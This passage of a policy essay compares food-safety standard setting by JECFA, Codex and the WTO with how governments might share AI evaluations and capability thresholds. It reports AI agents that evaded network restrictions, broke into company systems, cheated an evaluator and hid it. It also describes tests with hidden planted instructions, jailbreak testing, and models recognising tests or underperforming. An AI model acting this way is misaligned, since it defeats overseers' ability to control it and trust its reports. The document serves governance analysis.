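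The dose at the start of the calculation also depends on how many animals were tested. If a dose harms one animal in 50, a test on 20 animals will show no harm about two times in three. A smaller study is therefore more likely to miss a harm, which makes the product look safer unless assessors allow for the study's size.

Comparing acceptable intakes with people's diets also takes judgement. JECFA estimated that some European children consume 4.8 milligrams of steviol glycosides, another group of sweeteners, per kilogram of body weight a day, against an acceptable intake of 4. It still thought harm unlikely, because the estimate assumed that manufacturers add the maximum permitted amount to every food in which the EU allows these sweeteners. At the same meeting, JECFA decided to stop using crude screening methods, which tend to overestimate consumption. Its estimates for some additives will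 probably fall as a result, even if people eat the same amount of them.

The word "acceptable" is accurate because JECFA has already decided how much doubt to tolerate about whether results in rats apply to people, even though it does not tell Codex what level to permit in a soft drink. Governments accept this arrangement partly because JECFA publishes the dose and the safety factor, so they can see what it decided.

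### The network that tests AI models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest counterpart for AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but the network could, without the Chinese government's help, test Chinese models whose weights are public.

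The members changed the network's name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable methods. Limiting the network's promise to measurement probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The American testing centre belongs to NIST, the country's standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", reasons that won't make it easier for China to join.

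Under its old name, the network had already run three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore's was the lowest, at 89.9 percent. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

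The second exercise examined whether safeguards work outside English. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Malay, Cantonese and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The results come from a single run per language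 with few human graders, so they are better evidence about how to test than about the two models.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. One part gave two models about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. The highest rates in the earlier conversational tests were about 99 percent, though those tests used different models and topics.

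The models used as graders also did poorly. One disagreed with the human graders in about 23 percent of cases and the other in 28 percent, mostly because they were too lenient. A shared tester that relied only on automatic grading would therefore have reported these agents as safer than people judged them to be.

In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking problems. The agents solved almost no additional problems when they could read and write twice as much text per attempt (5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million). Faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 percent of the problems the agents failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although it has one of the largest testing programmes and most of the leading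 developers.

### From joint tests to written guidance

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points about testing that the members agreed on. They include deciding what to measure before starting, reporting uncertainty, and describing methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also choose whether to measure the best a model can do or what it does in ordinary use, and adjust the test to match.

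Some questions the members left open matter more to a government choosing a threshold. They had not agreed on what information evaluators should keep secret, how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or whether evaluations should use risk models, which describe how a capability could lead to real-world harm. Officials need a risk model to turn a score into an estimate of *p*.

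The network's first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, followed in July 2026, alongside a meeting in Seoul. It is for independent evaluators who run automated tests. As a starting point, it advises them to use 70 to 80 percent of the questions to refine their prompts and settings and to keep the rest unseen for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the test to the same questions they report results on. It also advises them to run each question several times, check automatic grades against a sample of human ones, and keep full logs with the model version, prompts and settings.

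The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or the interpretation of results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

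The network does not set thresholds. It has never declared a model too dangerous to release, and its members have not agreed on a score at which any of them would have to act. JECFA goes much further, calculating an acceptable intake and stating whether current consumption is a concern. The network's work so far resembles agreeing on how to run the rat studies that precede such a calculation. This is useful preparation for a common standard, but the network's ten members do not necessarily have similar rules.

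### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises evidence but runs no tests. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel describes its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. Governments approve the main summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line. The AI panel's findings need no such approval, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The AI panel can therefore publish quickly, but governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they never approved.

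The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerns agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The panel concluded that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could control more capable ones.

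The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, so the five invented governments would have no number to compare with their risk tolerance. It reviewed options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. The governments would still have a good reason to pool information, because the panel observed that no single country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

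On the same day, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Neither the panel nor the testing network does this today.

### Whether measurement can be kept apart from tolerance

A sceptic could argue that governments cannot share a measurement and keep their own tolerance, because whoever designs the test has already decided how cautious to be. The network's pilot supports this. The three teams also gave Llama a reading test, this time deliberately using different instructions. Britain and Singapore kept theirs basic, while the Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 82.7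 in the American test. If a government had set a capability threshold at 80 (an invented figure), the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

Evaluators call this work elicitation, and how hard they try depends partly on which mistake they fear more. They may miss a dangerous ability if they try too little, or report an ability that almost no real user would bring out if they try too hard.

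The way evaluators count successes can matter even more. If a model completes a particular cyberattack in 5 percent of its attempts, each independent of the others, its average score is 5 percent. If one success is enough, the score is 40 percent with 10 attempts and over 99 percent with 100. If the model must succeed in at least three of five attempts, the score is about 0.1 percent. The right choice depends partly on whether attackers can fail 99 times without being caught. Evaluators often don't know that, and then they have to choose how pessimistic to be.

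Officials face a similar choice when they report a range. In the earlier invented example, B, C and D each made a decision that depended on which estimate they used. An evaluator that published only one bound would in effect be deciding for them.

Even the definition of a safe answer can contain an unstated preference. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it refused a harmless task outright, including one with a hidden trap. A company that wants a useful assistant would agree with that rule, but a government worried only about theft might count the refusal as safe. The participants also found borderline tasks, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Completing such a task counted as a pass only if the graders thought the request was harmless.

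Governments can use a test that isn't neutral, and the sceptic is right that none is, if they can see the choices inside it and replace the ones they dislike. A government that thinks 100 is too small a safety factor for polysorbates can divide 2,500 by 200 and get 12.5 without running another rat study. In the agents exercise, graders recorded the reason for each pass or failure, so a government that considers refusals safe can recount the results on that basis. If an evaluator reports both bounds and the central estimate, B, C and D can each choose which to use.

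Evaluators can recalculate test results for smaller limits than the ones they used, but not for larger ones. When Seah and colleagues studied limits on how much text an agent could use, they ran the hacking tests with generous limits, then worked out the success rate for many smaller limits by counting only the runs that had finished within each. Elicitation is similar, since evaluators can't learn from the logs of a low-effort test what a determined user would have achieved. A shared evaluator should therefore test as hard as its most cautious member wants and also report results for lower levels of effort, which less cautious members could use.

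Such tests are expensive. The French institute in the network recommends starting with light tests and testing further when the result could change a decision. For governments A to E, this would mean concentrating on models whose estimated risk is close to one of their five limits. If even the pessimistic estimate is below A's limit, further testing won't change any government's decision.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold test questions about biological or chemical weapons and successful ways around safeguards. Publishing this material could help criminals, and developers might train future models on the questions. The reply to the sceptic is therefore weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, where differences in tolerance matter most. Members could share the material confidentially, but governments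 outside the group would still have to trust the result. Food regulators have a milder version of this problem. At the Nanjing meeting, JECFA couldn't settle whether a group of emulsifiers damages genes, partly because it lacked data that the EU's food safety agency had.

An AI model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, whereas a polysorbate has the same effect on a rat whether or not anyone is measuring it. The network's guidance tells evaluators to report any sign of this, and warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Even if evaluators disclosed every prompt and setting, another government couldn't correct for behaviour that nobody detected. It would have to widen its margin of uncertainty, and there isn't yet enough evidence to determine by how much.

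Finally, some ministries won't have the staff to recalculate the estimate and will probably use the number at the top of the report, even if the assumptions behind it are in an appendix. Members of a shared body therefore need to agree on which estimate goes there, and a cautious member has good reason to insist that the upper bound appear beside it.

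## Writing a threshold that governments can compare

Once governments trust the same tests, they can try to agree in advance on which results would require action. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would jointly define when a frontier model's risks would be severe if not reduced. Their examples included help with chemical or biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The signatories included the United States but not China.

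Governments have not since agreed on a common threshold. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained none, and the American and British governments declined to sign it. The New Delhi summit a year later did not produce one either.

Companies did more than governments. At the same Seoul summit, 16 of them promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. By December 2025, nine of 12 published company policies contained capability thresholds, according to a count by the research organisation METR cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). But each company chose which dangers to cover and used its own wording and tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the thresholds. Governments that want a common rule first have to decide what kind of rule to write.

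### Four kinds of rule

A risk threshold limits the probability or expected size of a harm. American and European aviation regulators, for example, ask manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Governments can compare such limits directly, but they have to agree on how to estimate the risk and how much of it to tolerate. They differ most on how much to tolerate. Estimates are also harder to make for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can learn how often a valve fails by watching thousands of valves, but nobody has similar data on AI catastrophes, so a developer could meet the limit by choosing favourable assumptions. If the limit applied to each model separately, a developer could also release ten models just under it and create almost ten times the permitted risk.

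A capability threshold requires safeguards once a model can do a particular thing, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. Governments only have to agree on the ability and how to test for it, not on the probability of a catastrophe. Their different risk tolerances still matter, because a cautious government will want to set the threshold at an ability that a permissive one considers harmless. A developer can keep a model's test result below the threshold by putting little effort into the test, training the model to do badly on it, or waiting until after the test to add powerful tools.

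Some laws use computing power as a cruder substitute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Governments can easily compare these numbers, and an auditor can check them without testing the model. But a developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more dangerous model with less computing power.

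A duty of process requires developers to assess their models, publish their own thresholds and keep to them. Governments have to agree only on the procedure, which makes this the easiest rule to negotiate and the weakest. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for falling below a shared minimum, because the law contains none. A developer can therefore write a lax framework, or loosen a strict one as its next model approaches a threshold, so two countries could pass the same law and end up with very different levels of protection.

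In an article of 28 September 2026, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China adopt graded response levels, with stronger measures as risk rises. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, a Chinese institute with links to the Ministry of State Security. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report based on coverage in the South China Morning Post, says Liu thinks AI is changing too quickly for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He wants the two governments to monitor how the risks change and decide how to respond at each level.

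Liu wants the two countries to agree first on what degree of autonomy is dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Each country would keep its own AI policy, and neither would have to share model weights or core technology. He also wants American companies to disclose more, because outsiders struggle to assess the risks of closed models. That request would burden American developers more than Chinese ones, many of which already publish their weights.

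Governments that use response levels still need a fixed threshold for when a developer must stop training, but they can settle easier questions first. Two governments might agree that a developer must report any model that breaks out of its test environment, while still disagreeing about what would justify a halt. Officials can evade the system by assigning a lower level than the evidence supports, especially if the next level's requirements are expensive.

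The level also has to measure whatever justifies the response. In June 2009, the World Health Organization moved a new strain of influenza to the top of its six-phase pandemic scale because of how widely it had spread. The change activated vaccine contracts that some governments had already signed. The illness was mild for most people, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat, although its scale had never measured severity. The WHO later abandoned the six phases.

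The United States and China will need to agree on at least one threshold for their planned channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested notifying when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered an American health database without damaging anything would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes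 in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies making these decisions at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the quantitative study of risk during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a technology's risks and society's representatives should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

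Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has deliberated democratically about such a figure for AI. They say AI companies and safety organisations have instead set their own, vaguer standards, and have used competition with China and speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI quickly. They are mainly concerned with military systems, which they think should meet the same safety standards as other defence equipment.

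They are right about who wrote the thresholds, but the gap exists because governments did not follow up on Seoul. Legislatures have since filled a small part of it. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These laws set the size of the harm but not the probability at which a developer must stop.

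Governments couldn't use Starr's number alone for AI either. He distinguished individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. A model with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would expose each person to a risk of 100 in a million, which is within his upper limit. Khlaaf and West associate autocracies with a heavy emphasis on societal risk, and report Starr's view that democracies use both measures. To forbid the model in this example, a common rule for frontier AI would need limits on both kinds of risk.

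### Turning company policies into a common measure

Anterola and colleagues try to derive a common minimum, or floor, from what companies have already written. They compare the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

Google DeepMind bases its cyberattack threshold on expected harm, while OpenAI bases its "High" threshold on ability. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's applies when a model can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model with this ability would cross only OpenAI's threshold if it caused little additional harm, perhaps because few attackers could get access to it. Anthropic had postponed the question of a cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy,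 then dropped it in the February 2026 version, which had no such threshold.

The difference had practical consequences in April 2026. Testers used a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for this result to trigger. Anthropic still limited access to the model, but outsiders had no published rule for judging its precautions.

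Anterola and colleagues put such policies on one scale by calculating expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply *N*, the number of attempts in a year, by *P*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and by *h*, the average harm from a success. They do this with the AI model and without it (the baseline), then subtract the baseline. They add up the differences for ten types of attack and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access.

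Ransomware attacks on large companies show how the calculation works. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of damage each, for a baseline of $100 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, would add 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000. If 60 percent of those succeed, the 3,000 additional successful attacks would cause $12 billion of additional harm.

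The 60 percent success rate comes from six completions in ten attempts on the simulated network. The paper also gives a lower estimate of 8.4 percent, found by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, most of which are between 50 and 90 percent. At that rate, the same 5,000 attempts would produce 420 successes and $1.68 billion of additional harm. The table applies the paper's multipliers for this type of attack to both figures.

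| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Additional harm a year if 60 percent succeed | Additional harm a year if 8.4 percent succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publishes the weights | 2 | $24 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Ordinary public access | 1 | $12 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million | $15 million |

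Suppose governments set a limit of $1 billion a year for this type of attack alone. With safety filters, the model would be far over the limit on one estimate and just under it on the other. Two governments that accept the formula, the limit and every other input could still disagree about whether the developer may release the model.

Neither success rate is a good estimate. Attacks on a simulated network only roughly indicate how often criminals would succeed against real companies. The 8.4 percent rate also conflicts with the paper's baseline, in which half of all attacks succeed without AI, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. If we used 8.4 percent for every attempt, old and new, the formula would show the AI model preventing more than $80 billion of harm. A shared body that preferred the lower rate would therefore have to revise the baseline too.

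### What the dollar estimates can support

Across all ten types of attack, the paper estimates additional harm of $67.9 billion a year if the public has access to a model like Mythos Preview. The estimate falls to $39.3 billion with safety filters and to $320 million if only vetted customers have access. Using the lower success rate for the two types of attack that rely on the simulated network would reduce the estimate for public access to about $52 billion.

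These totals depend on guesses that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge are their own. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose the attempts, success rates and damages for the ten types of attack so that the baseline adds up to that figure. The multipliers combine guesses about who can get access, how much of the model's ability remains, how fast attackers can use it and how often monitoring fails, plus an allowance for leaks. The team assumes that vetting keeps out almost all petty criminals but few state agents posing as customers, and no measurements support the values yet.

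The estimates also leave out any help the model gives to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the harm from the less skilled attacks, the total for public access would fall to $30.7 billion.

A more serious problem is that about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small businesses. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to models well below the frontier and do little to identify models with unusual abilities.

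The $1 billion figure comes from the California and New York laws, where it describes damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total damage from many crimes, most of them small. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. The difference matters a great deal to a government writing a rule, because whether it considers a million frauds costing $1,000 each as bad as one attack costing $1 billion depends on its risk tolerance.

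### A usable floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for cyberattacks that doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack in even one attempt. Testers would fix the number of attempts beforehand, use the same software for every model, and allow 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Anterola and colleagues found no model from before 2026 that had completed the attack, so the first completions mark a visible change in ability. They also think governments would argue less about a cutoff of "more than zero" than about a figure such as 5 percent.

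The threshold includes a statistical condition meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. The lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate must be above zero. But the chosen interval, Clopper–Pearson, always has a lower end above zero if the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The condition therefore adds nothing to the simpler rule that one completion is enough.

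Luck would still affect the result. With ten attempts, the model with a 5 percent success rate from the earlier example would usually stay below the threshold, while one with a 1 percent rate would cross it about 10 percent of the time. More attempts would make the more capable model more likely to cross it, but also the weaker one. If governments want to treat the two differently, they still have to name a success rate and require enough attempts to tell whether a model is above or below it.

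They would also have to fix the token limit. Models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens, and in the developers' tests this improvement had not levelled off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and a determined attacker might pay for them. If the limit isn't updated as computing gets cheaper, a dangerous model will be more likely to pass the test, because attackers will be able to afford more tokens than the test allows.

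Anterola and colleagues would add higher levels for models that find new vulnerabilities by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets. Some automated systems have already reached the first of these levels, at least in open-source software. One group reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The simulated attack remains the most practical starting point because an independent tester can repeat it now. Checking a company's safeguards is harder because the tester would need the company's records of stolen accounts, failed identity checks and successful jailbreaks. No existing body can demand these records from every company and penalise those that fall short of a common minimum standard.

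### Why there is no biological floor yet

The three companies' policies agree more closely on biological weapons. Each has a threshold for models that give substantial help to people with limited training or resources. But similar wording is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its own threshold for known weapons.

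A biological attack requires several stages to succeed, and AI may help with only some of them. A hypothetical plan with three stages that have success rates of 50, 10 and 2 percent would succeed 0.1 percent of the time. If AI made the first stage certain to succeed, the overall rate would only double, to 0.2 percent, but raising the third stage's rate to 20 percent would increase the overall rate tenfold, to 1 percent. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. The practical stages probably limit attackers more, and few tests measure how much AI helps with them. Multiplying the rates can understate the risk, because an attacker who fails at a stage one way may succeed another way.

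Researchers can compare the cyber estimates with crime reports, but modern history has almost no sophisticated biological attacks with which to compare biological estimates. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a number. They say a floor would need an expert panel's estimates of how much AI raises the success rate at the practical stages, with the uncertainty stated. No panel has yet produced such estimates.

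Anthropic's trials show why a numerical threshold would be premature. The company measured how much its models improved people's plans and treated a doubling as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without margins of error, and the newer model may have detected that it was being tested. Under a legal limit of two, Opus 4.5 would have passed by a margin that could easily be chance.

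Companies have dealt with this uncertainty by changing the burden of proof. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its High threshold for biological risk, but applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold. Governments could write this into a common rule by requiring safeguards unless the developer shows that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A permissive government would object that almost no capable model could pass this test. The burden of proof can decide more cases than the number in the threshold, so negotiators should explicitly agree on who bears it.

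### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research could contribute to many different harms, so Anterola and colleagues measure how quickly models improve instead of estimating harm. OpenAI's threshold is met when a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's is met when the rate of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

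The paper reconciles OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures by counting progress beyond the usual amount. A year at twice the usual speed gives two years' progress, and three months at five times the usual speed give 15 months' progress, so both add one year. The proposed floor is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

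Mythos Preview scored 161, below the floor. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 just over four months earlier, so scores rose at a rate of about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the rate for earlier Claude models, which improved by about 16 points a year. The result is approximate because Anthropic calculated the scores with its own selection of tests and the paper takes them from a chart.

Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, which makes it the easiest of the three floors to apply now. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are equivalent only over the periods the paper chose. A company that improved its models at four times the trend for a year would make three extra years' progress. It would meet Anthropic's doubling test, provided automation was a plausible cause, but would never reach the common floor. The floor follows the least demanding policy, so it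 is easier for all three companies to accept but less useful to a cautious government. A better rule might limit the total additional progress over any period of up to a year.

A company could also avoid the floor by delaying a release. With a trend of 16.4 points a year, a model must gain about 20.4 points in three months to reach five times the trend. Releasing the same model a month later lowers the calculated rate to below four times the trend. According to the paper, it would be better to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date. The test also detects an acceleration only after it has happened, when the company already has a stronger model to use for research.

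### Whether a clear line helps governments cooperate

Experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest that governments may cooperate better when they know where danger begins. In a study published in 2012, they put 400 students into groups of ten to play a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member. If the group gave too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member money from a separate fund. Before deciding, students could propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge.

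In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each member €15. Most groups gave enough. Groups did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, groups typically gave fewer than 100 chips, which was too few even in the best case.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the group has exactly 150 chips and needs 150, a student who takes back a €1 chip gains €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip paid the student, but loses €15 in the resulting catastrophe. If the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, taking back one chip within that range raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This costs the student €0.15 on average, so the student still gains by keeping the chip. The group loses overall, because the added risk and lost payments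 cost its ten members €2 in total, more than the €1 chip is worth.

In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds, and groups cooperated much better once the range was small. This fits the payoffs above, under which keeping a chip stops being profitable when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. A little more research may therefore not improve cooperation if it leaves the range too wide.

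The findings apply only partly to legal limits. In the game, crossing the threshold automatically punished everyone. If a government lets a developer exceed a legal limit, that government may face no consequences unless others respond or the model causes harm. Governments can also draft a precise limit without knowing where the real danger begins. The students all faced the same costs and losses, whereas governments face different ones. With AI, one careless developer might cause a catastrophe, however much the others contribute.

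The experiments do support precision in the measurements behind a legal limit. If a developer can change a test result by adjusting the number of attempts or the token budget, a limit that looks exact becomes a range again, and each government can claim that its own companies comply. That is a good reason to write the testing method into the agreement along with the number.

A known threshold also encourages people to go right up to it. Students who knew they needed 150 chips had no reason to give 170, and a developer that knows the legal limit has little reason to stay well below it. This leaves little margin if negotiators set the limit too high. A cautious government that suspects they did will want either a lower common limit or the right to set a stricter one at home.

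## Letting some governments depart from the common standard

Governments can share a standard without adopting identical rules, and one way to do this is to let each be stricter at home. Members accept the same reference point and method of measurement. The agreement then has to state in which direction a member may depart from that point and what obligations it has to the other members if it does.

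A free floor lets any member set stricter rules without giving reasons, but no member may set looser ones. A duty to justify lets a member be stricter only if scientific evidence supports the stricter rule. A system of declared differences lets a member fall short of the standard as long as it tells the other members.

The Montreal Protocol expressly allows governments to adopt measures stricter than its limits. The European Community ended almost all production of CFCs, the best known of the ozone-destroying chemicals, a year before the protocol required it to, and did not have to justify doing so. Governments may likewise set capital ratios for banks above the Basel Committee's minimums without giving a reason.

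Countries have little reason to object when another country acts faster than required to protect the ozone layer. They have more reason to object to a strict food rule, because it can keep out their farmers' products, and a government might adopt it mainly to please its own farmers. Trade law therefore requires a government with a stricter food rule to support it with evidence.

### The duty to justify a stricter food rule

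The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears trade disputes between governments. Since 1995, its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement) has applied to rules on food safety and on animal and plant diseases.

Its central concept is the "appropriate level of protection", the level a government considers appropriate to protect human, animal or plant life or health within its territory. According to a note, many members call this the "acceptable level of risk". This level corresponds to the risk tolerance *t* in the earlier examples, and each government sets its own.

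Article 3 of the WTO's SPS Agreement covers how national rules relate to international standards, which for food safety are the Codex standards. If a rule conforms to the standard, WTO judges presume that it is lawful. A government can also base its rule on the standard but adopt only parts of it, in which case the presumption doesn't apply. Article 3.3 lets a government aim for more protection than the standard provides if it has a scientific justification or has set its level of protection in line with Article 5.

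Article 5.1 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment. Under Article 5.5, they must avoid arbitrary differences between the levels of protection they choose in different situations if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Under Article 5.6, they may not restrict trade more than they need to in order to achieve their chosen level of protection. When there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on what it knows, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

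Suppose that the residue Codex allows in a food carries a lifetime cancer risk (*p*) of one in a million, and a government accepts only one in ten million (*t*). Article 3.3 lets the government choose the lower number, but Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment showing that the Codex limit leaves too much risk. If an enforceable limit a tenth as high would reduce the risk enough, Article 5.6 would probably rule out a total ban. If scientists could not yet estimate the risk, Article 5.7 would allow a temporary restriction while they tried.

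In practice, the agreement puts pressure on governments that are stricter than Codex standards, but not on those that fall below them. Exporters complain about rules that shut them out, but rarely about a foreign government that protects its own consumers too little. A WTO representative told the Codex Alimentarius Commission that governments with measures stricter than Codex texts could have to justify the difference if another government challenged them.

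### The vote on beef hormones

The longest test of these rules was the dispute over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A British minister told the UK Parliament that the ban had applied throughout the Community since 1988 and covered imported meat (Hansard, 1995).

In July 1995, Codex members met in Rome to consider maximum residue limits for five of the hormones. JECFA had already judged them safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Spain, speaking for the EU, asked to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference planned for later that year. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session records that the motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and members adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

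The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the commission's decision to become more transparent, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Five EU governments dissociated themselves from that warning. (Codex split even more evenly in 2012 over ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, according to FAO (2012).)

The British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind member countries. That was true of Codex itself, but the SPS Agreement, which had taken effect in January, gave Codex standards legal weight. The EU could no longer argue that there was no international standard for its ban to exceed.

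### What the WTO's judges decided

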